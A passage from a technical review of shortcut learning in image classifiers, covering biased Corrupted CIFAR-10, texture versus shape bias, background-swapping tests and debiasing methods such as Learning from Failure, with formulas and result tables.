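Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, adapted the coloured lines to study self-supervised networks and called the dataset Spurious CIFAR-10. They trained a network without labels on the biased images, then trained a linear classifier on its features using a balanced set in which the line did not predict the class. In one set of runs, average accuracy was 69.3%, but accuracy on the worst combination of class and line colour was only 41.1%. Balancing the classifier's training data evidently did not make up for what the features lacked. But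 the worst combination may also include an unusually difficult class, so the 28-point gap isn't purely a measure of reliance on the line.

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, made a version called L-CIFAR10 to compare ways of scoring robustness. They varied the correlation between line and label from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, giving 101 settings, and made 25% of the labels wrong at random. A network that recognises every object can therefore match only about 75% of the labels, so at the strongest settings the line can be the better predictor. In biased Corrupted CIFAR-10, the object always matches the label but the corruption sometimes doesn't, so a network that could already recognise every object would gain nothing from the corruption.

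Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few marked images are enough. They added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 1,000 training images of one class, such as airplanes, and to no other class. Some patterns were small shapes, and others were random noise over the whole image. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the probability of the marked class rose by more than a set threshold:

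$$f_{\text{airplane}}(x + \text{pattern}) - f_{\text{airplane}}(x) > 0.1$$

Here $f_{\text{airplane}}(x)$ is the probability the network gives to "airplane" for image $x$. The program clips the marked image's pixel values to the allowed range before passing it to the network. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 were enough to raise this count noticeably. Random shifts of the images during training didn't prevent it. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

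The noise patterns generally had a stronger effect than the small shapes. This suggests that networks learn a mark more easily when it covers the whole image, although the noise also changed far more pixels, and Yang and colleagues didn't match the patterns for the total amount of change. Their noise was also identical in every marked image, whereas Gaussian noise in biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 is different in each image. A network can learn the identical noise as one fixed arrangement of pixels, but to use Gaussian noise as a shortcut, it has to recognise what thousands of different random patterns have in common.

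## From 2019: tests that separate texture and background from the object

Both CIFAR-10 benchmarks corrupt the object and its surroundings together. To find out whether a network relies on the background, a researcher has to change the background while keeping the object the same, and then do the reverse. Testing for reliance on texture similarly requires changing the texture while keeping the object's shape. Most tests of this kind use ImageNet photographs. The closest equivalent for CIFAR-10 sorts the test photographs by background colour.

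### Four networks with the same score

Suppose a blur filter could treat a frog and its pond separately, so that each test photograph had four versions. These invented accuracies show how four networks might do:

| What the network uses | Clean | Only object blurred | Only background blurred | Both blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 95% | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| The background | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
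| Some of each | 95% | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Whichever of the two is clear | 95% | 95% | 95% | 70% |

CIFAR-10-C provides only the first and last columns, in which the four networks are identical. In symbols, let $a_{ij}$ be a network's accuracy, where $i$ is 1 if the object is corrupted and $j$ is 1 if the background is. The total drop then has three parts:

$$a_{00}-a_{11} = (a_{00}-a_{10}) + (a_{00}-a_{01}) + (a_{10}+a_{01}-a_{00}-a_{11})$$

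The total loss has three parts: the loss from damaging the object alone, the loss from damaging the background alone, and the extra loss from damaging both at once. These are 10, 10 and 5 points for the third network, and 0, 0 and 25 for the fourth. Testing more corruptions doesn't help separate the parts, because each new total adds three more unknowns.

Relying on the background could improve a corruption score. Blur erases a frog's legs but barely changes the green of a pond, because it averages pixels that are already similar. A network that recognised ponds might therefore lose less accuracy than one that recognised legs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurry or distorted.

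### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, such as AlexNet or ResNet-50.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a texture but a single bottle does not.

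Simpler pictures had given ambiguous results. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but that could mean either that they depend on texture or that such pictures look nothing like their training photographs. The repainted pictures are closer to natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised separately. They showed the pictures to the networks and to ten people, and told the people that there was no right answer. Their measure counts how often an answer follows the shape:

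$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 42.9% for AlexNet down to 17.2% for VGG-16, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested a ResNet-50 on 1,200 pictures from the same collection. The model's answers matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither.

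These figures don't measure background reliance. The objects were originally on plain white backgrounds, and in the main experiment style transfer repainted the whole picture, so elephant skin covers both the cat and the background. A network that classifies the image as "elephant" could be using either area.

Hermann and colleagues asked whether convolutional networks inevitably prefer texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small copies of another letter, and both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They ran a similar comparison on ImageNet-C, treating the type of corruption as the "texture" and the object as the "shape". Papers on biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 have adopted the same broad use of "texture".

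They concluded that the preference comes mainly from the training images. The standard way of training on ImageNet crops each photograph at random, sometimes to less than a tenth of its area, which often cuts the object's outline but leaves its texture. Milder crops, together with noise, blur and colour changes, turned a ResNet-50 from a network that mostly follows texture into one that mostly follows shape. Each row adds a change to the row above:

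| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Altering 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Noise and blur in training thus raise shape bias. Yin and colleagues found that noise in training also raises accuracy on many corruptions. Shape bias and accuracy on corruptions could therefore rise together even if neither causes the other.

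### Does a preference for shape make networks robust?

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph keeps its large shapes but takes its surface patterns from a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the class. To check this, they trained a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top-five accuracy was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylized version. A full ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images reached 79.0% on them and had a shape bias of 81%.

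A ResNet-50 trained on both stylized and ordinary images had a mean corruption error of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, down from 76.7 with standard training. Its performance improved strongly on thirteen of the fifteen corruptions, all except zoom blur and brightness. The network was slightly less accurate on clean photographs (74.6% against 76.1%), so general accuracy can't explain the gain. Geirhos and colleagues explain it by arguing that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

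Two findings weaken the evidence for this explanation. The shape bias of 81% and the corruption error of 69.3 come from different networks, the first trained only on stylized images and the second on ordinary photographs as well. The stylized-only network also did worse than the standard one on blurred images, though a network that relied on overall shape should have done well on them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges.

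Stylizing also makes the training images far more varied, which could improve robustness by itself. To separate the two explanations, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, needed images that encourage the use of shape without adding variety. They used edge maps, line drawings that a program traces from the photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes with each of several kinds of image, and then trained it further with ordinary photographs added. All the networks reached about 87% on clean photographs. The middle columns count answers on 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture:

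| Images used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Across the six networks, the correlation between the number of shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04, although six networks are too few for a precise estimate. Every network trained with style transfer was more robust than the two trained without it. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as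 styles taken from paintings.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles cause the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. Their results show that more shape bias doesn't always mean more robustness, but they don't rule out that some shape features help, because a network trained on clean line drawings may depend on the sharp edges that noise and blur destroy.

They also retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the ordinary network's internal features, like the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that TENT adjusts. They used labelled images with the test corruption, so the results are not a fair benchmark entry. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. Retraining the same numbers on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network evidently already had features that survive blur and features that respond to shape, but made little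 use of them. Hermann and colleagues found something similar when they trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's internal features. It could identify the shape in 77.9% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 65.6%, although AlexNet's own answers mostly followed texture.

A CIFAR-10-C score, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether a network relies on shape. These experiments all used large ImageNet photographs, and a frog 20 pixels long in a CIFAR-10 image has much less texture for a network to rely on.

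### Swapping backgrounds

The most direct way to test reliance on backgrounds is to cut the object out and paste it onto a different background. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. Accuracy could drop after pasting because of the new background or because pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene. To separate these effects, they made two pasted versions, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. Both versions have the same kinds of flaw, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network gains from a background that fits the class.

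| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet (%) | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The control changes the conclusion because the two networks lost nearly the same amount between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but the class of the background accounts for less than a third of the first network's loss and more than two thirds of the second's. Across all the networks tested, the loss due to the background's class was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether larger training sets or finer classes explained this contrast, but neither accounted for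 much of it.

Backgrounds contain much information about the class. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed reached 40% to 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. For about 35% of the test photographs, a network classified the original correctly but failed once the object had a random background, though this count includes failures caused by pasting the object onto a new background. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This worst-case figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary change of scene causes a mistake.

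More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but the gap between their accuracy on matching and random backgrounds tended to be smaller. A network can therefore learn more about backgrounds and still depend on them less. Training on random backgrounds reduced this dependence much further, raising accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowering it somewhat on the original photographs.

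The size of an object matters too. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in rectangles, filled the gaps using an image-generation program, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. A standard ResNet-50 gave these results with the object in the centre:

| Share of the picture the object fills | Original background (%) | Random background (%) |
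|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 46.6 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 28.4 |
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 8.7 |

With a random background, the network kept 71% of its accuracy on the largest objects but only 23% on the smallest. This result doesn't settle whether CIFAR-10 networks rely heavily on backgrounds, because Fatima and colleagues varied the object's share of the picture as well as its size in pixels. CIFAR-10 objects are small in pixels but often fill much of the 32-by-32 frame.

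### Noise on one side of the outline

Swapping replaces a background with a different scene. A test closer to CIFAR-10-C would leave the scene in place and corrupt only part of the picture. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with a dataset they call RIVAL10. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes that match CIFAR-10's, and hired workers outlined the object in each. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and Gaussian noise $n$, the two corrupted versions of a photograph $x$ are

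$$\tilde{x}_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{clip}(x + n \odot (1-m))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first version has noise only on the object and the second only on the background. The noise had seven strengths, with standard deviations from 0.12 to 0.82. Even the weakest is above CIFAR-10-C's maximum of 0.10, although large photographs tolerate noise better.

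Some networks resist noise in general, so Moayeri and colleagues scaled the difference in accuracy by the largest difference possible at the same average:

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

RFS stands for relative foreground sensitivity, $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ are the accuracies with noise on the object and on the background, and $\bar{a}$ is their mean. If a network scores 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, the mean is 70% and the gap is 20 points. The largest possible gap with that mean is 60 points, between 40% and 100%, so the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A negative RFS means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

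On average, noise on the object did more damage, but the networks differed widely. ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples had the lowest RFS, much lower than that of standard ResNets. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked background reliance to weakness against adversarial examples. SimCLR, the self-supervised method, had the next lowest RFS. Stronger noise raised RFS in transformers but hardly changed it in ResNets.

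The results also varied by class. For ships, noise on the background was often more harmful than noise on the ship. The paper names birds as a second such class in one place and cats in another. Maps of the areas that most affected the answers often highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. An average over ten classes can therefore hide a strong reliance on backgrounds in one or two of them.

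When each pixel gets the same amount of noise, the larger region gets more noise in total. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise in each region and got similar results.

Noise on the background can disrupt a network that doesn't use the background as a clue to the class, because later layers combine features from the whole picture. Nagarajan and colleagues' brightened line had this kind of effect. Background noise may also make the outline of the clean object easier to detect. RFS therefore measures sensitivity to damage in each region, but not how much of that sensitivity comes from losing information about the class. The comparison between matching and random backgrounds isolates the effect of losing that information.

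### CIFAR-10 sorted by background colour

CIFAR-10 has no masks. In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Ming-Chang Chiu, Pin-Yu Chen and Xuezhe Ma instead labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs with the colour that covers most of the area around the object, and called the result CIFAR10-B. If two colours tie, the label is the more distant one, so sky takes precedence over grass. An eighth group, "others", holds photographs with no dominant colour or no visible background. One person labelled all the photographs, and two others checked 500 of them and agreed with 91.8% of the labels.

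The colours are far from evenly spread:

| Class | Green | Blue | Brown | Gray | White | Black | Red | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 417 | 75 | 238 | 64 | 56 | 49 | 15 | 86 |
| Deer | 604 | 99 | 227 | 27 | 8 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Ship | 71 | 711 | 56 | 88 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Airplane | 85 | 609 | 102 | 112 | 81 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Truck | 121 | 278 | 177 | 180 | 187 | 24 | 2 | 31 |

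More than half of the photographs with a blue background show a ship or an airplane. Using only background colour, and always guessing the most common class in each colour group, would give an accuracy of about 23%. Background colour is therefore a clue to the class in CIFAR-10, but much too weak to explain accuracies above 95%.

Chiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and compared its accuracy on the different colour groups within each class. They measured the spread with a weighted standard deviation,

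$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_i w_i - 1}}$$

where $s_i$ is the accuracy on group $i$, $w_i$ depends on the number of photographs in the group, and $\bar{s}$ is the weighted mean. They then combined the ten classes by averaging the squares of their spreads and taking the root, and called the result MacroStd. For ordinary training it was 2.24 percentage points. So accuracy on a typical group differs from the class average by about two points, although the paper's charts show much larger gaps for the worst group in some classes, notably airplanes, birds and deer.

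Those worst groups are hard to interpret because some contain few photographs. Only four deer photographs have a red background, so one mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Airplanes, birds and deer all have at least one group with fewer than ten photographs.

Weighting by group size reduces this problem but doesn't remove chance from the score. Suppose that background colour had no effect, and that a network with accuracy $p$ made its mistakes at random among the $N$ photographs of a class. If each weight is simply the number of photographs in its group, the expected spread over $G$ groups would be about

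$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)\,p(1-p)}{N-1}}$$

With eight groups, 1,000 photographs and 95.16% accuracy, this is 1.80 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other training methods, beside the published results:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | MacroStd | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.16 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| Mixup | 95.96 | 2.17 | 1.65 |
| AutoAugment | 95.82 | 2.11 | 1.68 |
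| Cutout | 95.94 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| CutMix | 96.17 | 1.91 | 1.61 |
| FlowAug, lowest MacroStd | 96.22 | 1.65 | 1.60 |

(FlowAug is Chiu and colleagues' own method, which uses a generative model to vary the overall style of the training photographs.)

Most of the measured spread could be chance. Removing the chance part, by subtracting squares, leaves about 1.3 points for ordinary training, which is probably a real but small difference between groups. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes and only 100 test photographs in each, chance would give a spread of 10.9 points, and the measured spread is 12.24. Part of the improvement from better training is also automatic, because a network that makes fewer mistakes has less random spread. Chance alone would therefore make MacroStd fall as accuracy rises, similar to the correlation of −0.89 that Chiu and colleagues found and took as support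 for their measure.

Even the real part of the difference isn't necessarily due to reliance on backgrounds, because sorting photographs by background, unlike swapping backgrounds, doesn't hold the object fixed. The frogs on green and the frogs on white are different frogs, in different poses and perhaps of different species, and a green frog is harder to make out on grass.

The colour labels also apply to CIFAR-10-C. Chiu and colleagues used them at severity 1 and report that accuracy varied less between colour groups with FlowAug than with the other training methods. They show this in a chart, but don't say whether corruption widened the differences found on clean photographs. A wider spread would be hard to interpret anyway, because some spread is expected from chance. For a single corruption, it is already 2.8 points at 86.9% accuracy, which is what the Wide ResNet tested by Guha Majumdar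 and Saha achieved at severity 1. The closest evidence from CIFAR-10 therefore shows a weak association between background colour and accuracy, but it is still unknown whether corruption makes networks depend more on the background.

### A test for photographs 32 pixels wide

Recent work on larger photographs provides most of the methods needed for a better test. *Waterbirds*, a standard dataset for studying shortcuts, consists of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) swaps the land and water backgrounds without changing any pixel of the bird. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows each of its 33 classes against every one of its backgrounds, so that no background predicts a class. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) swaps backgrounds in ImageNet using published object masks. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness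 against Spurious Backgrounds* uses one program to find the object in a training image and another to fill the hole it leaves. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) cites earlier studies that corrupted only the background, by adding Gaussian noise or applying the style of a painting.

For small photographs, the easiest source of masks may be RIVAL10, because its classes already match CIFAR-10's. A researcher could shrink its photographs and masks to 32 by 32, train a network on one part and test it on the rest as follows:

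1. Exclude the pixels along the object's edge, where shrinking mixes object and background. For a roughly round object of 300 pixels, this removes about a fifth of it.
2. Choose a patch of fixed size and shape, and place it once on the object and once on the background. Equal patches change equal areas, and their borders don't trace the object's outline.
3. Make four versions of each photograph, with the patch corrupted in neither place, on the object, on the background or in both. Use the same random noise in each place, and calculate any blur only from pixels on the same side of the outline.
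4. Apply every corruption to every class equally often, including added textures as well as noise and blur.
5. Repeat the test with each object pasted onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class.

The four versions would measure the three parts of the accuracy drop separately. The pasted backgrounds would show how much of the background part comes from losing a useful clue. A background from a random class contains no such clue, so any loss from corrupting it is general disturbance. If noise on the background lowers accuracy by six points when the background fits the class and by one point when it doesn't, about five of the six points come from losing the clue.

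RIVAL10's test set of roughly 5,000 photographs would be large enough to clearly detect differences as large as those Xiao and colleagues found, at least in the overall figures. If 10% of the answers change between right and wrong from one version to another, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points overall and 1.4 points for a single class.

The same masks would allow a more informative version of the 2020 benchmark. One training set would put the class-linked corruption only on the object, and another would put it only on the background. In both sets, the corrupted patches would be the same size and the corruption would match the class in 99% of images. Each network would be tested on photographs with the corruption in either place. If the network trained on corrupted backgrounds labelled a truck as a frog because of blur behind the truck, that would be direct evidence that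 it relies on the background.

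## 2020 to 2026: methods for ignoring the corruption

At 99% alignment, biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 has 49,500 training images that fit the shortcut and 500 that don't. A debiasing method has to learn more from those 500 or create more images like them. Some methods use only the class labels used in ordinary training. Others also need a corruption label for every training image, or a validation set in which the corruption doesn't predict the class. Researchers already have the corruption labels in this benchmark because they apply the corruptions themselves. With real photographs, someone would have to notice the shortcut before labeling it.

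### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed along with their dataset, uses only class labels. It trains two networks at the same time on the same batches. The biased network should learn only the shortcut, and the debiased network's training concentrates on the images that the biased one gets wrong.

To keep the biased network biased, they replace the usual loss with generalised cross-entropy:

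$$\mathrm{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$, and $q$ is a constant, set to 0.7. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which determines how each image changes the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

CE is ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$. At the start of training, $p_y$ is about 0.1 for every image, so the factor $p_y^{\,q}$ is about 0.2. Suppose the network then learns that blur goes with frogs and fog with birds. It gives "frog" a probability of 99% for a blurred frog and 1% for a foggy frog. The factor rises to 0.99 for the blurred frog and falls to 0.04 for the foggy one. Ordinary cross-entropy would have a larger gradient for the foggy frog, because the network gets it wrong, but the factor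 reduces that gradient by 96%. As $q$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies each image's loss by a weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the debiased one. If the debiased network gives "frog" a probability of 60% for both images, the weights are:

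| Image | Loss of biased network | Loss of debiased network | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred frog (aligned) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Frog in fog (conflicting) | 4.61 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The foggy frog counts about 47 times as much as the blurred one. If every exception in the training set had the foggy frog's weight and every other image had the blurred one's, the exceptions would carry about a third of the total weight instead of 1%. In practice, the program smooths the losses over time before calculating the weights, which makes training more stable.

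All this assumes that the training set has some exceptions and that a network learns the shortcut before the object. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the second assumption in a simplified model with two classes:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned images. At 99% alignment, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.98, so the shortcut has to be only slightly stronger than the object. At 60% it would have to be five times as strong. When the condition holds, the expected loss is higher on exceptions than on aligned images, but the proof guarantees this only for an initial period. A network that goes on to fit the exceptions as well stops being a useful guide to which images they are.

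An ablation by Nam and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of generalised cross-entropy and changed nothing else. On the weather and digital corruptions at 99% alignment, the debiased network scored 25.15% on the unbiased test set, compared with 41.37% for the full method and 22.72% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore depends on stopping the biased network from learning too much.

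### What happens to the aligned images

Learning from Failure raised accuracy on conflicting images from 14.24% to 39.55%. The accuracy identity from the 2020 benchmark gives the other side of the result:

$$A_{\text{aligned}} = 10 \times 41.37 - 9 \times 39.55 \approx 58\%$$

A network trained the ordinary way classified about 99% of the aligned images correctly. Compared with that network, the debiased one correctly classifies about 2,280 more of the conflicting images in the 10,000-image test set and about 410 fewer of the aligned ones. This raises overall accuracy on the unbiased test set, where nine images in ten are conflicting. On images with the same 99% alignment as the training set, accuracy would fall from about 98% to about 58%.

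Some fall was to be expected, since a network that ignores the corruption can't use it to classify aligned images. But the same network reached 80% when trained without any shortcut, so 58% is well below what it can achieve by recognising the object. The weights may explain part of this gap. An aligned image's weighted loss is $W(x)$ times the debiased network's loss, and by the formula this product can't exceed the biased network's loss, which was 0.01 for the blurred frog. If the debiased network starts to misclassify blurred frogs, their weight falls further, so training does little to correct the mistake.

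The paper's description of its learning curves is more favourable, with the debiased network at about 80% on both kinds of image and the ordinary network at 100% on aligned images and 50% on conflicting ones. The final test scores on the corrupted photographs are far from these figures. The description fits the Colored MNIST results much better. On those digits, Learning from Failure got 74% of conflicting images right and, by the same calculation, about 72% of aligned ones, while ordinary training got 45% of the conflicting ones.

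The calculation depends on two published averages being consistent, and in this paper they aren't always. For ordinary training at the mildest severity, the appendix lists 35.37% on the unbiased test set and 44.23% on its conflicting images, which would make the aligned accuracy negative. The 58% figure looks sounder, because the same calculation gives 63% at 95% alignment, 56% at 98% and 59% at 99.5%.

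### Methods that use knowledge of the corruption

Nam and colleagues compared their method with three that use more information. HEX assumes that the shortcut is a texture but doesn't need labels for it. It summarises an image by how often pixels of one grey level occur next to pixels of another, and removes from the classifier's features whatever this summary can predict. REPAIR and Group DRO both need the corruption label of every training image. REPAIR reweights the images so that the network's features carry as little information about the corruption as possible. Group DRO sorts the images into 100 groups, one for each combination of class and corruption, and minimises the highest group loss.

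The table shows the results for weather and digital corruptions at 99% alignment. The last column comes from the accuracy identity.

| Method | Unbiased test (%) | Conflicting only (%) | Aligned only, implied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.72 | 14.24 | 99 |
| HEX | 16.62 | 8.37 | 91 |
| REPAIR | 32.42 | 33.05 | 27 |
| Group DRO | 32.11 | 28.04 | 69 |
| Learning from Failure | 41.37 | 39.55 | 58 |

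Learning from Failure beat both methods that had the corruption labels, even though the REPAIR figure is the best of four variants. One likely reason is that labelling the exceptions doesn't add more of them. At this alignment, 90 of the 100 groups contain five or six images each, and a network can get the loss on such a small group close to zero by memorising it. The advantage also depends on the corruptions. With noise and blur, Learning from Failure reached 41.29% and Group DRO 39.57%, and the two were level at 99.5% alignment.

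REPAIR seems to have overcorrected, since its implied accuracy is lower on aligned images than on conflicting ones. A network that had merely stopped using the corruption should do about equally well on both.

HEX did worse than no debiasing at all. Its network classified about 91% of the aligned images correctly and 8% of the conflicting ones, so it was still relying on the corruption rather than guessing. The method evidently left information about the corruption in the features and removed some that helped identify the objects.

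Some of the corruptions, such as brightness and saturation, are hardly textures, but that can't fully explain HEX's shortfall. The noise and blur list consists mostly of changes to the relation between neighbouring pixels, which is what HEX measures. HEX should have done better there, but its shortfall was similar, with a score of 14.42% against 20.71% for ordinary training. At 32 by 32 pixels, the relation between neighbouring pixels may also carry a good deal of information about the object, so a method that removes it would lose the speckle of a frog along with some of the noise. HEX could also have been poorly tuned.

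The failure wasn't limited to one laboratory's setup. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, with a ResNet-18 and a different selection of corruptions, HEX scored 14.81% at 99% alignment and ordinary training 25.82%. The same comparison includes ReBias, which trains a classifier to differ from a second network that sees only small patches of the image. On Colored MNIST, ReBias raised accuracy from 52% to 87%. On the corrupted photographs it scored 25.72%, no better than ordinary training. So two methods built to remove local patterns, by quite different means, both failed to remove these corruptions. Whatever "texture bias" means in papers on this dataset, it isn't a useful guide to which method will work. (EnD, a method that uses corruption labels, didn't help either, at 25.46%.)

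### Making new exceptions

Even a perfect set of weights would leave only 50 unblurred frogs to learn from. The 4,950 blurred frogs show far more poses and colours. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* tries to use that variety by separating each image's features into two parts and recombining them:

1. One encoder produces features $z_i$, which should describe the object, and another produces $z_b$, which should describe the corruption. Each has its own classifier, and both classifiers see $z_i$ and $z_b$ together.
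2. The corruption classifier trains with generalised cross-entropy and the object classifier with the weights from Learning from Failure. Each classifier's errors change only its own encoder.
3. After 10,000 training steps, the program also shuffles the $z_b$ features among the images in a batch, and trains both classifiers on the new combinations.

The loss for the shuffled features is

$$L_{\text{swap}} = W(z)\,\mathrm{CE}(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{GCE}(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}), \tilde{y})$$

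where $C_i$ and $C_b$ are the object and corruption classifiers, $y$ is the class of the image that supplied $z_i$, $\tilde{y}$ is the class of the image that supplied $z_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $z_i$ comes from a blurred frog and $z_b$ from a noisy truck, the object classifier should answer "frog" and the corruption classifier "truck". In effect, the combination is a noisy frog, although the program never draws one.

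At 99% alignment the method scored 36.49%, while Learning from Failure scored 33.07% in the same comparison. At the other alignment ratios the gain was between one and two points. These gains are modest for a method that in principle turns thousands of blurred frogs into exceptions. One reason may be that the program calculates the weight $W(z)$ before the swap, so a blurred frog keeps its low weight even after its blur features are gone.

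The paper's ablation gives a much larger gain, but it conflicts with the paper's other results. It lists 32.81% for a version that swaps features from the start of training and 52.31% for the full method, which starts swapping later. The main results give 36.49% for the full method in what should be the same setting, and a separate analysis gives 35.63%. These two lower figures are close to each other, and if they are right, delaying the swaps adds about four points instead of nearly twenty. In the separate analysis, replacing an image's corruption features with another image's lowered the object classifier's accuracy by only half a point, to 35.14%, so the classifier had largely stopped using those features. Its remaining errors must come mostly from the object features, which may be poor or may still contain traces of the corruption.

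*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* makes new images by blending the pixels of existing ones. It first trains a network that gives less and less weight to images it often misclassifies, and treats the images it never gets right as suspected exceptions. It then blends a suspected aligned image $x_1$ with a suspected exception $x_2$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

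With $\lambda$ at 0.3, blending a blurred frog with a truck in fog gives an image that is 30% frog and 70% truck, with a label mixed in the same proportions. A small additional network sets the distribution of $\lambda$ and is trained to make the blends as hard to classify as possible.

The method reached 50.8% at 99% alignment. A simpler version, with a fixed distribution for $\lambda$, shows which part of it matters:

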